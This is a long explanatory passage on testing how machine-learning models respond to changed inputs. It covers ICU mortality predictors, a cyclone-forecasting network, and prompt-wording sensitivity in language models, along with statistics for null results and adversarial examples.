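*Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (*Communications Medicine*, 2025) tested whether models that predict patient mortality react to rare but dangerous values. Pias, Afrose and colleagues trained the models on 48 hours of measurements from intensive-care patients. Their main data set had 21,139 patient records, and 13.2% of the patients died in hospital.

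Most of the 177,507 test cases were made by taking five real survivors with healthy measurements and moving one or more of their vital signs into ranges considered critical in the medical literature. The changed values stayed in those ranges for the whole 48 hours. In critical cases, the models were expected to predict death, meaning a risk above a threshold such as 0.22.

The test values stayed between each vital sign's observed minimum and maximum, so a simple range check would have passed them all. But they were far from most of the data. Pias and colleagues measured the shift with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one distribution would have to move to match another. The distance from the training data was 33.4 for the cases with several altered vital signs and 12.4 for the ordinary test data.

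These are the shares of critical cases that three of the models recognised:

| Model | One vital sign critical | Several vital signs critical |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% |
| LSTM, a neural network for sequences | 37.8% | 45.7% |
| Channel-wise LSTM, which first processes each vital sign separately | 22.4% | 69.3% |

Pias and colleagues reported that the models missed 66% of the dangerous cases, though results varied by model and test. Logistic regression detected danger at only one end of each vital sign's range, because its predicted risk either only rose or only fell as the vital sign increased. When six vital signs were all raised to critically high values, it gave every patient a lower risk than before.

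More complex models did not solve the problem. Random forests reacted to most vital signs but not to very fast breathing, while two kinds of boosted trees reacted little to any of them. The predicted risks may have stayed flat because the trees made their last splits where data were plentiful, but the study did not test this. Transformers correctly gave higher risks for very low and very high systolic blood pressure, but not for very slow breathing or very high temperatures.

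Neither creating extra cases of death for training, with SMOTE or AdaSyn, nor giving deaths more weight brought much overall improvement. SMOTE creates new cases between existing ones, so it can't supply values more extreme than those in the data.

The labels are the weakest part of the study. Doctors reviewed only 18 cases, and the other labels came from rules in the literature. A patient with one abnormal measurement may well survive with treatment, and the models learned from treated patients. Some cases are also implausible, such as two days of very slow breathing with otherwise healthy measurements. The 177,507 cases were derived from too few patients to show how much the results vary between patients. A more defensible test is whether predicted risk rises as a vital sign becomes dangerous, but several models failed this weaker test too. The channel-wise LSTM, for example, barely reacted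 to abnormal glucose or low oxygen.

### A weather model trained without strong cyclones

Pias and colleagues had no real outcomes for their invented patients. Weather researchers can avoid this problem by removing real extremes from the training data and testing the model on them. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) did this with FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps. A grey swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

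The training data covered 1979 to 2015. Sun and colleagues made five versions:

- the full data;
- data without any moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5 and 25% of the data;
- data of the same reduced size that kept those cyclones and left out other moments at random;
- data without strong cyclones in the Western Pacific only;
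- data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only.

They trained five networks on each version of the data, from different random starting points, and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, and the pressure in all 20 fell below 970 hPa. At each of two stages of a storm's growth, each network made 51 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, for a total of 5,100 forecasts per stage for each version of the data.

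The networks trained on the full data forecast the strengthening fairly well, though they underestimated it. The networks trained without strong cyclones barely forecast pressures below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. Having less data can't explain these failures, because the networks trained on randomly reduced data did about as well as those trained on the full data.

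This behaviour resembles a tree's constant output more than a ReLU network's straight line. It also came without warning. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all 255 forecasts from these networks showed the storm weakening at first, when it actually strengthened rapidly. So agreement between separately trained networks is poor evidence that a forecast is reliable, at least when the same cases are missing from all their training data.

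Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal the fault either. The networks trained without strong cyclones matched the others in forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones.

The study also shows why the range of a single variable can be misleading. The reduced training data still contained storms outside the tropics with pressures as low as those of Category 5 cyclones. These storms did not help the networks forecast strong tropical cyclones, probably because they form differently and have a different relationship between pressure and wind. The networks did benefit from strong cyclones in other oceans. When the training data lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean, the networks still forecast pressures well below 970 hPa for many storms there, and for 3 of 13 Western Pacific storms they did about as well as networks trained on the full data.

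Sun and colleagues tested only one model and one kind of extreme, because training each network took about a week on four specialised processors. They expect other weather models to share the weakness, since these learn in much the same way.

Later work partly supports them. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) cites a study by Zhang and co-authors in which physics-based models forecast record-breaking extremes better than AI models did. AI models can also struggle with storms of ordinary strength that behave unusually. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall, but did poorly on rare sudden turns.

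*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer models on 178 tropical cyclones and found more favourable results. The two in operational use improved on a leading physics-based system by a larger proportion near cyclones than globally. This is consistent with Sun and colleagues' findings, because the newer models' training data still included strong cyclones. These models can be better at forecasting severe storms and still fail on one unlike any in the record.

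Testing for that failure without retraining requires storms that have not happened. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, make them by searching for small changes to a real storm's starting conditions that lead to a chosen outcome. They altered Hurricane Fiona of 2022, which had moved north over the Atlantic, so that it turned west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The altered storm's lowest pressure was more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. Its path and strength come from a weather model, so a tester should check them with a separate physics-based model before treating them as the correct answer.

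## How much do language models change with the wording and format of a prompt?

Sun and colleagues could state how far their test storms lay beyond the training data because a storm's pressure is measured in units. Changes to a prompt have no comparable scale. Changing "likely" to "unlikely" adds two letters and reverses the meaning of a question, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. Text also has no minimum and maximum to define a test range. The tester therefore has to choose a set of alternative prompts and show that they all mean the same thing. Otherwise, a changed answer may be the right response to a different question.

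### Choosing the prompts

The easiest changes to defend are those that alter a prompt's format but keep its words. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) presents a grammar, a set of rules for building prompt formats. A format consists of fields, each of which might contain a label such as "Passage", a colon and the passage itself. The rules vary the capital letters in the label, the separator after it, the spacing between fields and the style of any numbering. Extra rules exclude layouts that people would be unlikely to write. A tester can then draw formats at random from this defined population.

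More evidence is needed to show that rewording and typing errors preserve a prompt's meaning. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) count a change as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt still contains the information needed to reach it. They checked the four changes most likely to break this rule: typing errors, deleted function words, merged words and split words. A language model compared 2,400 altered questions with the originals and found five that had lost crucial information. Three people labelled a smaller sample, and the model agreed with them in 94% of cases. Changes to phrases such as "greater than" are risky because even a small one can alter the logic of a question.

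This check shows that the altered questions are still answerable, but not that people write such questions. By default, the program that adds typing errors gives each word a 50% chance of containing one, which is far more than most users make. To measure how well a model performs for ordinary users, a tester would need to add errors at the rate those users make them.

Some studies label prompts "equivalent" too freely. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes five rewriting strategies as semantically equivalent, but one adds unrelated background and another deliberately introduces ambiguity. Its opening illustration counts a French greeting as a failed response to "Translate the sentence" and an English one as a successful response to "Please translate the sentence", although neither prompt names a language. A third version, "Translate to English", does name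 one.

Xie and colleagues scored a model's responses to 12,000 instructions, each written in 11 versions. Instructions with higher average scores varied less in score across versions, a pattern they call a scaling law. Part of this pattern could come from rewrites that damaged the task. For example, if ten versions of an instruction score 90 and one that has lost its meaning scores 10, the average falls from 90 to 83 and the standard deviation rises from 0 to 23.

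### Averages, individual answers and rankings

Suppose a model answers 100 questions under two wordings, A and B. It gets 70 right under both, 10 right only under A, 10 right only under B, and 10 wrong under both. It scores 80% with each wording, even though 20 answers change, because the 10 that go from right to wrong cancel out the 10 that go from wrong to right. The name audits in an earlier section found the same kind of cancellation.

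Rewording a prompt can change how models rank even when average scores barely move. If one model scores 80% with wording A and 78% with wording B, while another scores 79% and 81%, the first ranks higher with A and the second with B. A wording that lowers every model's score by ten points, however, leaves the ranking unchanged. A claim that models are "sensitive to prompts" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the average scores, the ranking, or both changed.

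For averages, Sclar and colleagues use the spread:

spread = highest accuracy over the tested formats − lowest accuracy over the tested formats

The spread between the highest and lowest accuracy is easy to understand, but it tends to grow with the number of formats tested. It also includes noise. If ten formats were equally good and each measured accuracy had an independent standard error of one point, the expected spread would still be about three points.

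For individual answers, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, proposed an index based on probabilities. Take N prompts x_1 to x_N with the same intent, and let y_j be the model's response to x_j, with a length of L_j tokens. The index for this set is:

ψ = [1 / (N(N − 1))] · Σ_i Σ_j (1/L_j) · |log [P(y_j | x_i) / P(y_j | x_j)]|

Each term in ψ measures how much the probability of a response changes when another prompt replaces the one that produced it. Averaging ψ over many sets of prompts gives the POSIX score. If two prompts both produce the one-token answer "B", but with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, both terms equal log 2, or 0.69, so ψ is 0.69 even though the answer is the same. If both probabilities were 0.8, ψ would be zero.

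The index doesn't use the correct answer, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer with the same confidence gets a perfect score of zero. Calculating the index also requires the probabilities of whole responses, which companies that sell access to a model often don't supply. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that ψ can be high even when two responses mean the same thing in different words.

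The tests covered eight open models, each with at most eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). For Llama-2-7B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the sensitivity index ψ averaged 0.08 for spelling errors, 0.16 for paraphrases and 1.12 for changes of template. The last figure means that the probability per token typically changed by a factor of about three. On open-ended requests, paraphrases had the largest effect for six of the eight models. Adding even one worked example to the prompt almost always reduced the index.

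### The 76-point spread of 2023

The best-known result comes from Sclar and colleagues, who found that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023, varied by up to 76 percentage points on one task depending on the prompt's format. The prompts included worked examples before the question (few-shot prompting).

That figure is an extreme, and the median spread was 7.5 points. The study covered 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and used three sizes of LLaMA-2, two versions of Falcon-7B and GPT-3.5-Turbo. For each task, Sclar and colleagues drew ten formats at random and kept the worked examples and their order fixed. One task in five had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) did not eliminate the differences.

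Testing every format on every question would take many runs, so the program tries a format on a small batch of questions, updates its estimate of that format's accuracy, and then favours formats that look promising. Half the runs go to finding the best format and half to finding the worst. Testing GPT-3.5 on 320 formats this way cost under $10 per task on average. The accuracy gap between the best and worst formats had a median of 6.4 points across tasks and a maximum of 56.

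The format also changed which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, switching to a second format put the other ahead by at least two points 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant. A format that suited one model often did not suit another, so giving every model the same prompt does not make a comparison fair.

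### How much comes from the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) replied in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how testers score answers. One common method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options and counts the highest as the model's choice, without using a written answer. A model trained for conversation might have begun with "The correct answer is", so all the option labels may have low probabilities, and small differences between them then decide the score. Another method searches the response for a fixed pattern and marks a correct answer wrong if it appears in a different form.

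Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks (public test sets), with 12 prompt templates for each. Four were open models with seven to nine billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models always chose the most probable next word. The researchers scored the answers by the usual rules and, separately, by asking Gemini 2.0 Flash whether each response matched the correct answer in meaning.

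Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge model, the standard deviation was about 0.5 points. The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, but 12 values with that range must have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, so one of the figures is wrong. A separate table supports the standard deviation of about 0.5 points.

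Rankings also became more stable. The next table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order:

| Benchmark | Usual scoring, four open models | Judge model, same four models | Judge model, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

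The middle column is the fair comparison because only the scoring changes. There, the ranking of models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, was still unstable. The rankings in the last column look more stable partly because it includes models that differ more in ability, which are easier to rank.

On a mathematics benchmark where the usual rules already recognised equivalent expressions, the rank correlation was 0.96 with either the rules or a judge model. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) proposes an alternative to using a judge model. Its method still compares probabilities but gives each option the score of its most probable paraphrase.

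Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, or 600 answers per benchmark. For 73% of questions, the 12 answers were either all correct or all wrong. The share was 88% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but only 52% on GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues interpret this as minimal variation. For the other 27% of questions, though, at least one template changed whether the answer was correct, and neither random word choice nor rigid scoring can explain those changes.

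Both readings fit the numbers. If each template independently had a 2.6% chance of changing whether an answer was correct, about 73% of questions would show no change across all 12 templates. Such changes would hardly affect a benchmark average, but they would matter to someone who asks a question only once.

Hua and colleagues' reply weakens the older evidence but does not overturn it. Sclar and colleagues' main results also came from comparing the probabilities of answer options, so the scoring method may account for a large part of their 76-point difference. But Hua and colleagues did not rerun those models, most of which had no instruction tuning and so might have given poor answers under any scoring method.

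### Thousands of variants per question

Most of these studies changed only a few features of the prompt. In 2025, Habba, Arviv and colleagues, in *DOVE*, varied five together: the wording of the instructions (13 versions), the answer options' labels (6), separators (7) and order (6), and whether the prompt included worked examples (2). These combine into 6,552 prompts per question. They used 100 questions from each of 78 data sets and five open models of one to eight billion parameters, which produced over 250 million perturbed prompts and outputs. The questions were multiple-choice, and the scoring picked the option closest in meaning to the model's response, which avoids some of the rigid matching that Hua and colleagues criticised.

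The accuracy of OLMo, a model with seven billion parameters, ranged from 1% to 99% across versions of the prompt on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. With 100 questions, chance alone could not produce such a range. One possible cause is the order of the options, since some versions always put the correct answer first. A model that always picked the first option would score 100% on those versions and could score near zero on others. Always picking the first option would be a serious fault, but a different one from misunderstanding a reworded question.

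Averaging over the other four features gives each feature's main effect, as in a factorial design. For Mistral-7B, the wording of the instructions alone changed accuracy by eight points. Habba and colleagues tried to find good prompts from a limited sample. Choosing the best value of each feature separately worked better than taking the best complete prompt in the sample, until the sample reached tens of millions of results. Main effects therefore contained much of the useful information, although interactions can still be large, as the code-generation study showed. Including worked examples in the prompt reduced the variation, but accuracy still ranged over more than 20 points in each data set that Habba and colleagues plotted.

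Wording can also distort the results of tests without correct answers. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, gave personality questionnaires to 13 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They compared the effect of wording with the effect of changing the persona the model had to adopt, which should affect the answers. Each question had 3,125 prompts, covering every combination of five personas and five versions each of the persona text, instructions, question and answer symbols. Even for the largest models, the wording and symbols accounted for more than half of the variation that the analysis could explain on many questions. The persona descriptions may have contained too little about personality to determine an answer, which could partly explain the result.

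### Newer and larger models

Romanou and colleagues tested whether larger models had outgrown the problem. They ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each kind of change, they recorded the drop in accuracy under the most harmful version and averaged it over the benchmarks. These are the results for four models, in percentage points:

| Model | Errors in words and spacing | Padding with symbols or blank space | Added context | Paraphrases |
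|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Damaged words lowered the large models' scores nearly as much as the small one's, while padding mostly affected the open models. Paraphrases lowered scores little, except for GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues note that a language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions clearer. All the drops are for the worst change of each kind, so a typical change would lower scores less. GPT-5 also ran at its lowest reasoning setting. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average drop under three kinds of word-level change only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

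A single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. That count includes cases in which only two neighbouring models swapped places, so the rank correlations are more informative. When prompts had no worked examples, the correlations were 0.63 to 0.67 with quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, and 0.87 to 0.91 with split words or extra spaces around punctuation.

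These numbers depend on the program used to change the prompts. *perturber* (2026) warns that small differences between such programs make results from different studies hard to compare. It quotes a maximum drop of 12% from an earlier version of Romanou and colleagues' work, but the current version gives about 21%.

Romanou and colleagues also divided the variance of right and wrong answers into a part from some questions being consistently easier or harder for a model and a part from changes between prompts on the same question. The prompt part was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. They ran each prompt only once, so these shares include any random variation between runs and are upper limits on the effect of the prompt.

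Prompts can account for a large share of the variance even when few answers change. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right under every prompt and the other 20% right under half the prompts. Its accuracy is 90%, the total variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the prompt part is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 56%. A weaker model might also get 20% of questions right under half the prompts, but get another 20% wrong under every prompt. Its accuracy is 70% and its prompt part is still 0.05, but its total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the share is only 24%. Both models are equally unstable, but the first has a higher share because it has fewer questions that it always gets wrong.

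Evidence on the leading models of late 2026 is still thin. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to invent an extraterrestrial creature and scored the novelty of the results, with ten responses per wording:

| Wording | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.26 | 3.20 | 3.07 | 2.16 |
| A | 6.57 | 5.40 | 4.10 | 3.43 |
| B | 3.80 | 3.80 | 2.53 | 2.00 |
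| C | 4.50 | 5.07 | 5.07 | 2.27 |
| D | 3.97 | 4.10 | 2.13 | 2.97 |
| E | 3.93 | 4.13 | 4.27 | 1.80 |

Claude Opus 5.5 comes first under the baseline and wording A, but third under C and E. GPT-6 Astra comes last under D and first under E. With ten responses each, chance could explain some of these reversals. Wording A, however, raised all four scores by at least a point. It asks for an "organism", which could be a plant or a microbe, so the models may have responded sensibly to a broader request. Wording C adds the detail that the creature "evolved". The task has no correct answer that would show whether the meaning stayed the same.

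*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) controlled more strictly for meaning and found less evidence that wording matters. It examines how models choose between protecting one party and the wider consequences. One model rewrote 285 prompts, and two others independently compared each rewrite with its original. The test excluded any rewrite that either of them objected to, which left 262. None of the four models tested showed a statistically reliable change in how often it put the protected party first. The paper limits this conclusion to the kind of rewrite it tested. Excluding doubtful rewrites makes it more credible that the rest keep the original meaning, but it may also remove the unusual wordings that affect models most.

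### Changes behind an unchanged answer

An answer can stay the same while the model's confidence in it changes, as the POSIX example showed. Qin, Wang and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, a study presented at the ICML conference in 2026, looked for changes in how groups of words affect that confidence. They started with v, the logarithm of the odds that the model gives the correct answer. They then masked words in the input and calculated how v responded. For the words "green" and "hand" in "He is a green hand", the interaction is:

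I = v(both words) − v("green" only) − v("hand" only) + v(neither)

This is the same difference of differences that measures an interaction between two factors. A large value means that the words together have an effect that neither has alone, in this case the meaning "beginner". Larger groups of words have longer formulas with alternating signs.

To compare two templates, Qin and colleagues calculate every interaction under both and keep those above a threshold under at least one. For each interaction they keep, they divide the difference between the two values by their average size. If an interaction is 1.7 under one template and 0.9 under the other, the result is 0.8 / 1.3 = 0.62. Their sensitivity score is the average of these results over interactions, pairs of templates and questions.

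One study tested 50 open models from six families. Small changes to a template, such as writing "ANSWER" for "Answer", could greatly change the interactions between words that the study measured, even when the model's answer stayed the same. Instruction tuning, larger size, worked examples and a dense architecture, in which every part of the network processes every word, were all associated with lower sensitivity. These factors mainly stabilised interactions between a few words, while those involving many words remained sensitive. Chatterjee and colleagues had found no consistent benefit from size or instruction tuning, but they compared only eight models and used a different index. Both studies found that worked examples help.

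The score is calculated only from the model's outputs for masked sentences, so it reflects the model's internals less directly than it sounds. Nobody would write such fragments, so the score shares the weakness of other tests that use implausible combinations. Qin and colleagues point out that the interactions reproduce the model's output for every masked input. Algebra guarantees this match, because a sentence of n words has 2ⁿ masked versions and 2ⁿ possible interactions. The match therefore doesn't show that the model reasons with these units. More useful evidence is that the score agreed well with a simpler measure, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer under different templates.

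### Why more questions do not remove the error

Wording also affects how certain a benchmark score is. Suppose a tester uses one prompt template for all questions, and that template happens to suit the model badly. It lowers the score on the whole set, and adding more questions with the same template does not average the loss away. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for the variance of an average score. Without the terms for other settings, it is:

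Var(average) = σ²_question/N + σ²_prompt/V + σ²_question×prompt/(N·V) + σ²_noise/(N·V·R)

N is the number of questions, V the number of wordings and R the number of repeats. Only V reduces the second term. Suppose results vary between questions with a standard deviation of 40 points, the wording shifts the whole average with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the last two terms are negligible:

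| Questions | Wordings | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 2.8 points |
| 40,000 | 1 | 2.0 points |
| 400 | 5 | 2.2 points |
| 40,000 | 5 | 0.9 points |

An ordinary confidence interval accounts only for variation between questions. With 40,000 questions and one wording, it would be based on a standard error of 0.2 points, a tenth of the true figure. Adding more questions with the same wording narrows the interval without reducing the error due to wording, which makes the interval more misleading. This applies only if the tester wants to know how the model performs across wordings. A company whose product always uses one template can treat it as part of the system.

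Messing applied the full method to a task in which judge models decide whether other models' responses are safe. Three judge models rated 141 pairs, each made up of a user's request and a model's response. They rated each pair under five versions of their instructions and at three temperatures (settings that control how randomly a model chooses words), with eight repeats of each combination. This took 50,760 calls and cost about $12.

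The largest source of variance, at 43.9%, was disagreement between judges about particular items. One judge might reject a response that another accepts, even if both call the same proportion safe overall. The wording of the judges' instructions and the temperature each contributed less than 5%. The wording figure doesn't measure how the models under evaluation respond to reworded requests.

The largest share of the variance can be easier to reduce than smaller shares. Disagreements about particular items partly cancel out when averaged over many items. Messing calculates that doubling the number of items would reduce the variance of the average by 38.7%. Using three judges and three wordings without repeats would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one of each, at nine times the cost. The full design would reduce it by only another 3%, at 120 times the cost.

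A small share of the variance can also matter when scores are averaged over many questions. On MMLU, Messing attributes 43.4% of the variance to differences between questions and 0.5% to the wording of the prompt. If the wording shifts scores on all questions equally, averaging over more questions reduces the error from the choice of questions but not the error from the wording. The two errors are about equal at 87 questions, since 43.4/87 is about 0.5, and over thousands of questions the wording would add far more error than the choice of questions.

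The shares don't carry over to other tasks. In the safety test, 94% of judgements were "safe", so a few borderline cases produced most of the variance. Analysing the same data on a log-odds scale raised the judges' share from 44% to 87%. In a separate analysis, the share also varied with the choice of judges, from 23.8% for the original three to 28.3% for three open models and 60.6% for three leading commercial ones. MMLU has correct answers to compare with, so disagreement between judges doesn't arise.

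Messing also treats the wording estimates as a lower limit, because a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the variants, and they may be more alike than instructions from five different people would be.

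## When does an unchanged output show that a system is insensitive?

In Hua and colleagues' marking exercise, 73% of the questions were right under all 12 prompt templates or wrong under all 12. The models may have been insensitive to the template on those questions. But an output can also stay the same when a system does depend on an input, because of how the system combines its inputs or how the tester measured the result.

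### How a real dependence stays hidden

The function f(x) = min(x, 1) rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. A tester who starts at x = 2 and moves x by 0.5 either way sees no change in the output, and the gradient there is zero. This is called saturation: the input has already had its full effect. Similarly, a spam filter that finds twenty suspicious phrases in an email may still rate it as almost certainly spam after the tester deletes one of them. The tester can reveal the effect by taking larger steps or by starting from a baseline where the output has not yet reached its limit.

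In redundancy, one input can do the work of another. The table compares two functions whose inputs are 0 or 1:

| Input (x1, x2) | max(x1, x2) | min(x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

If a system outputs the maximum of two binary inputs, changing either input alone from (1, 1) has no effect, although setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0. Similarly, deleting one copy of an instruction that appears twice in a prompt can leave the output unchanged even if deleting both would change it. Starting from (0, 0) reveals the effect of each input on the maximum, but not on the minimum, which stays at 0 until both inputs rise. So it helps to remove factors from a full input and also add them to an empty one, though this can still miss effects. If the output is the majority vote of three inputs, no single change from (0, 0, 0) or (1,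 1, 1) has any effect.

Effects can also cancel within a single case when a tester changes two inputs at once. Raising the baseline loan applicant's age from 40 to 60 lowers the predicted risk by one point, and cutting their employment from 10 years to 5 raises it by one point. A tester who makes both changes still gets 8%. Cancellation across cases, as in the name audits, is easier to find because the tester can record how much each output changed, regardless of direction.

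Noise hides small effects when there are too few repeats. Take the language model that scores loan applications from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 4 points between runs. Suppose that a typing error really lowers the average score by 1 point. With 25 runs of each version, a significance test at the 5% level would detect the drop only about 14% of the time. The number of runs of each version that gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ is:

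n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · s² / δ²

With s = 4 and δ = 1, the formula gives about 250 runs of each version. It also gives the detection limit of a completed test. With 25 runs of each version, the limit is about 3.2 points, and a report of "no effect" should include it.

A coarse output measure can also hide a system's response to a changed input. As in the loan example, decisions can stay the same while the predicted risk rises, and a classifier's top class can stay the same while its score falls. Recording the score as well as the class usually takes no extra work.

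### What zero changes in 300 trials rule out

Suppose a tester adds one random typing error to each of 300 different prompts, and the system's classification never changes. If the true probability of a change is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 9.5% for 30 trials, 0.99% for 300 and 0.1% for 3,000. It is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of trials. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when nobody in a study has had a particular side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives it for samples of more than 30.

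The result is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the true rate may be zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that using 3/n as a frequency can make unobserved side effects look more common than they are. But a limit of 1% isn't reassuring for a system that handles a million prompts a day, since it allows up to 10,000 changed answers daily.

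The calculation assumes independent trials. If the tester instead put 30 different errors into each of 10 prompts, and an error's effect depended mostly on the prompt, the 300 trials would provide little more information than 10 trials, for which the upper bound is 26%. The calculation also applies only to inputs drawn the same way as those in the test, so a test of short English prompts with one error each gives no bound for French prompts or prompts with ten errors. Finally, it assumes that the tester notices every change that occurs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the methods of detection were. If a check catches only half of all real changes, the upper bound for 300 independent trials doubles to about 2%.

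*Missing data as data* observes that a report of no burglaries means more if it comes from 99% of a town than from 10%. If a factor has only 50 possible levels and the system is deterministic, the tester can run all 50 instead of sampling. If the output never changes, this proves that the factor has no effect at that baseline.

### Finding no difference and showing equivalence

A significance test checks whether the data rule out a difference of zero. If they don't, the difference may be zero, or the test may be too small to detect a real one. Vohra and Ravikiran's name audit, for example, did not establish which was true for lending and triage.

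Testers can use an equivalence test to try to rule out differences large enough to matter. They first set a margin, such as 2 points on the 100-point scale. With that margin, the two versions count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies between −2 and 2. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the test combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin.

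Suppose that the observed difference is 0.5 points and the standard deviation is again 4:

| Runs of each version | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −1.4 to 2.4 | No | No |
| 100 | −0.4 to 1.4 | No | Yes |
| 2,500 | 0.3 to 0.7 | Yes | Yes |

Only the last two rows support the claim that the typing error makes little difference, although the last row also shows that the difference is real. With 25 runs, the tester can claim neither a difference nor equivalence.

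The tester has to set the margin before seeing the results, because anyone can choose a margin just wide enough to contain an interval that has already been calculated. The margin should be based on how the system is used, for instance on how many lending decisions a shift of 2 points would change. Individual scores can be unstable even when the averages are equivalent.

### Random changes and the worst change

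All these statistics describe typical changes. They say little about the worst change, especially when there are many inputs.

A function adds up 10,000 inputs, and a tester changes each one by a small amount e, choosing the sign at random. Most of the changes cancel, so the sum typically moves by about √10,000 · e = 100e. If all the changes have the same sign, the sum moves by 10,000e, a hundred times as far, even though each input still changes by only e.

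Suppose the system's decision flips when the sum moves by 1,000e. That is ten standard deviations for random signs, so a tester could run random trials for a lifetime without seeing a flip. But a flip requires only 5,500 of the 10,000 signs to point one way, instead of the 5,000 expected by chance. For equal weights, the ratio between the worst change and a typical one is the square root of the number of inputs, which is nearly 400 for the 150,000 values in a small colour image.

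*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) used this argument to explain why changes too small for a person to see can make many trained image classifiers choose the wrong class. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. Earlier explanations had attributed them to the complicated, non-linear behavior of neural networks, but the paper argued that a simple linear model with enough input dimensions has the same weakness. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this as the generally accepted explanation.

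A changed output is a fault only if the correct answer stays the same. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states that, for linear classifiers, adversarial examples exist if an input lies closer to the boundary where the classifier's answer changes than to the boundary where the true answer changes.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such changes take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless they are large. They also show that a confident output can be misleading. For one small photograph, an ordinary network's top score led the next by 10.2, but the lead disappeared within a distance of about 0.07. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, scaled so that changing one pixel value from its minimum to its maximum is a distance of 1.

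A tester can search for a harmful change instead of drawing changes at random. Finding one proves that the system is sensitive. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that a failed search shows only that this particular search found nothing. Stronger searches later defeated many defences that had seemed to work. The rule of three does not apply to a failed search, because the steps of a search are not independent draws from the inputs of interest.

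The right measure depends on the source of the changes. Random trials suit sensor noise and ordinary typing errors. The worst case matters if someone might choose the input deliberately or if even one failure is unacceptable.

### What a proof adds

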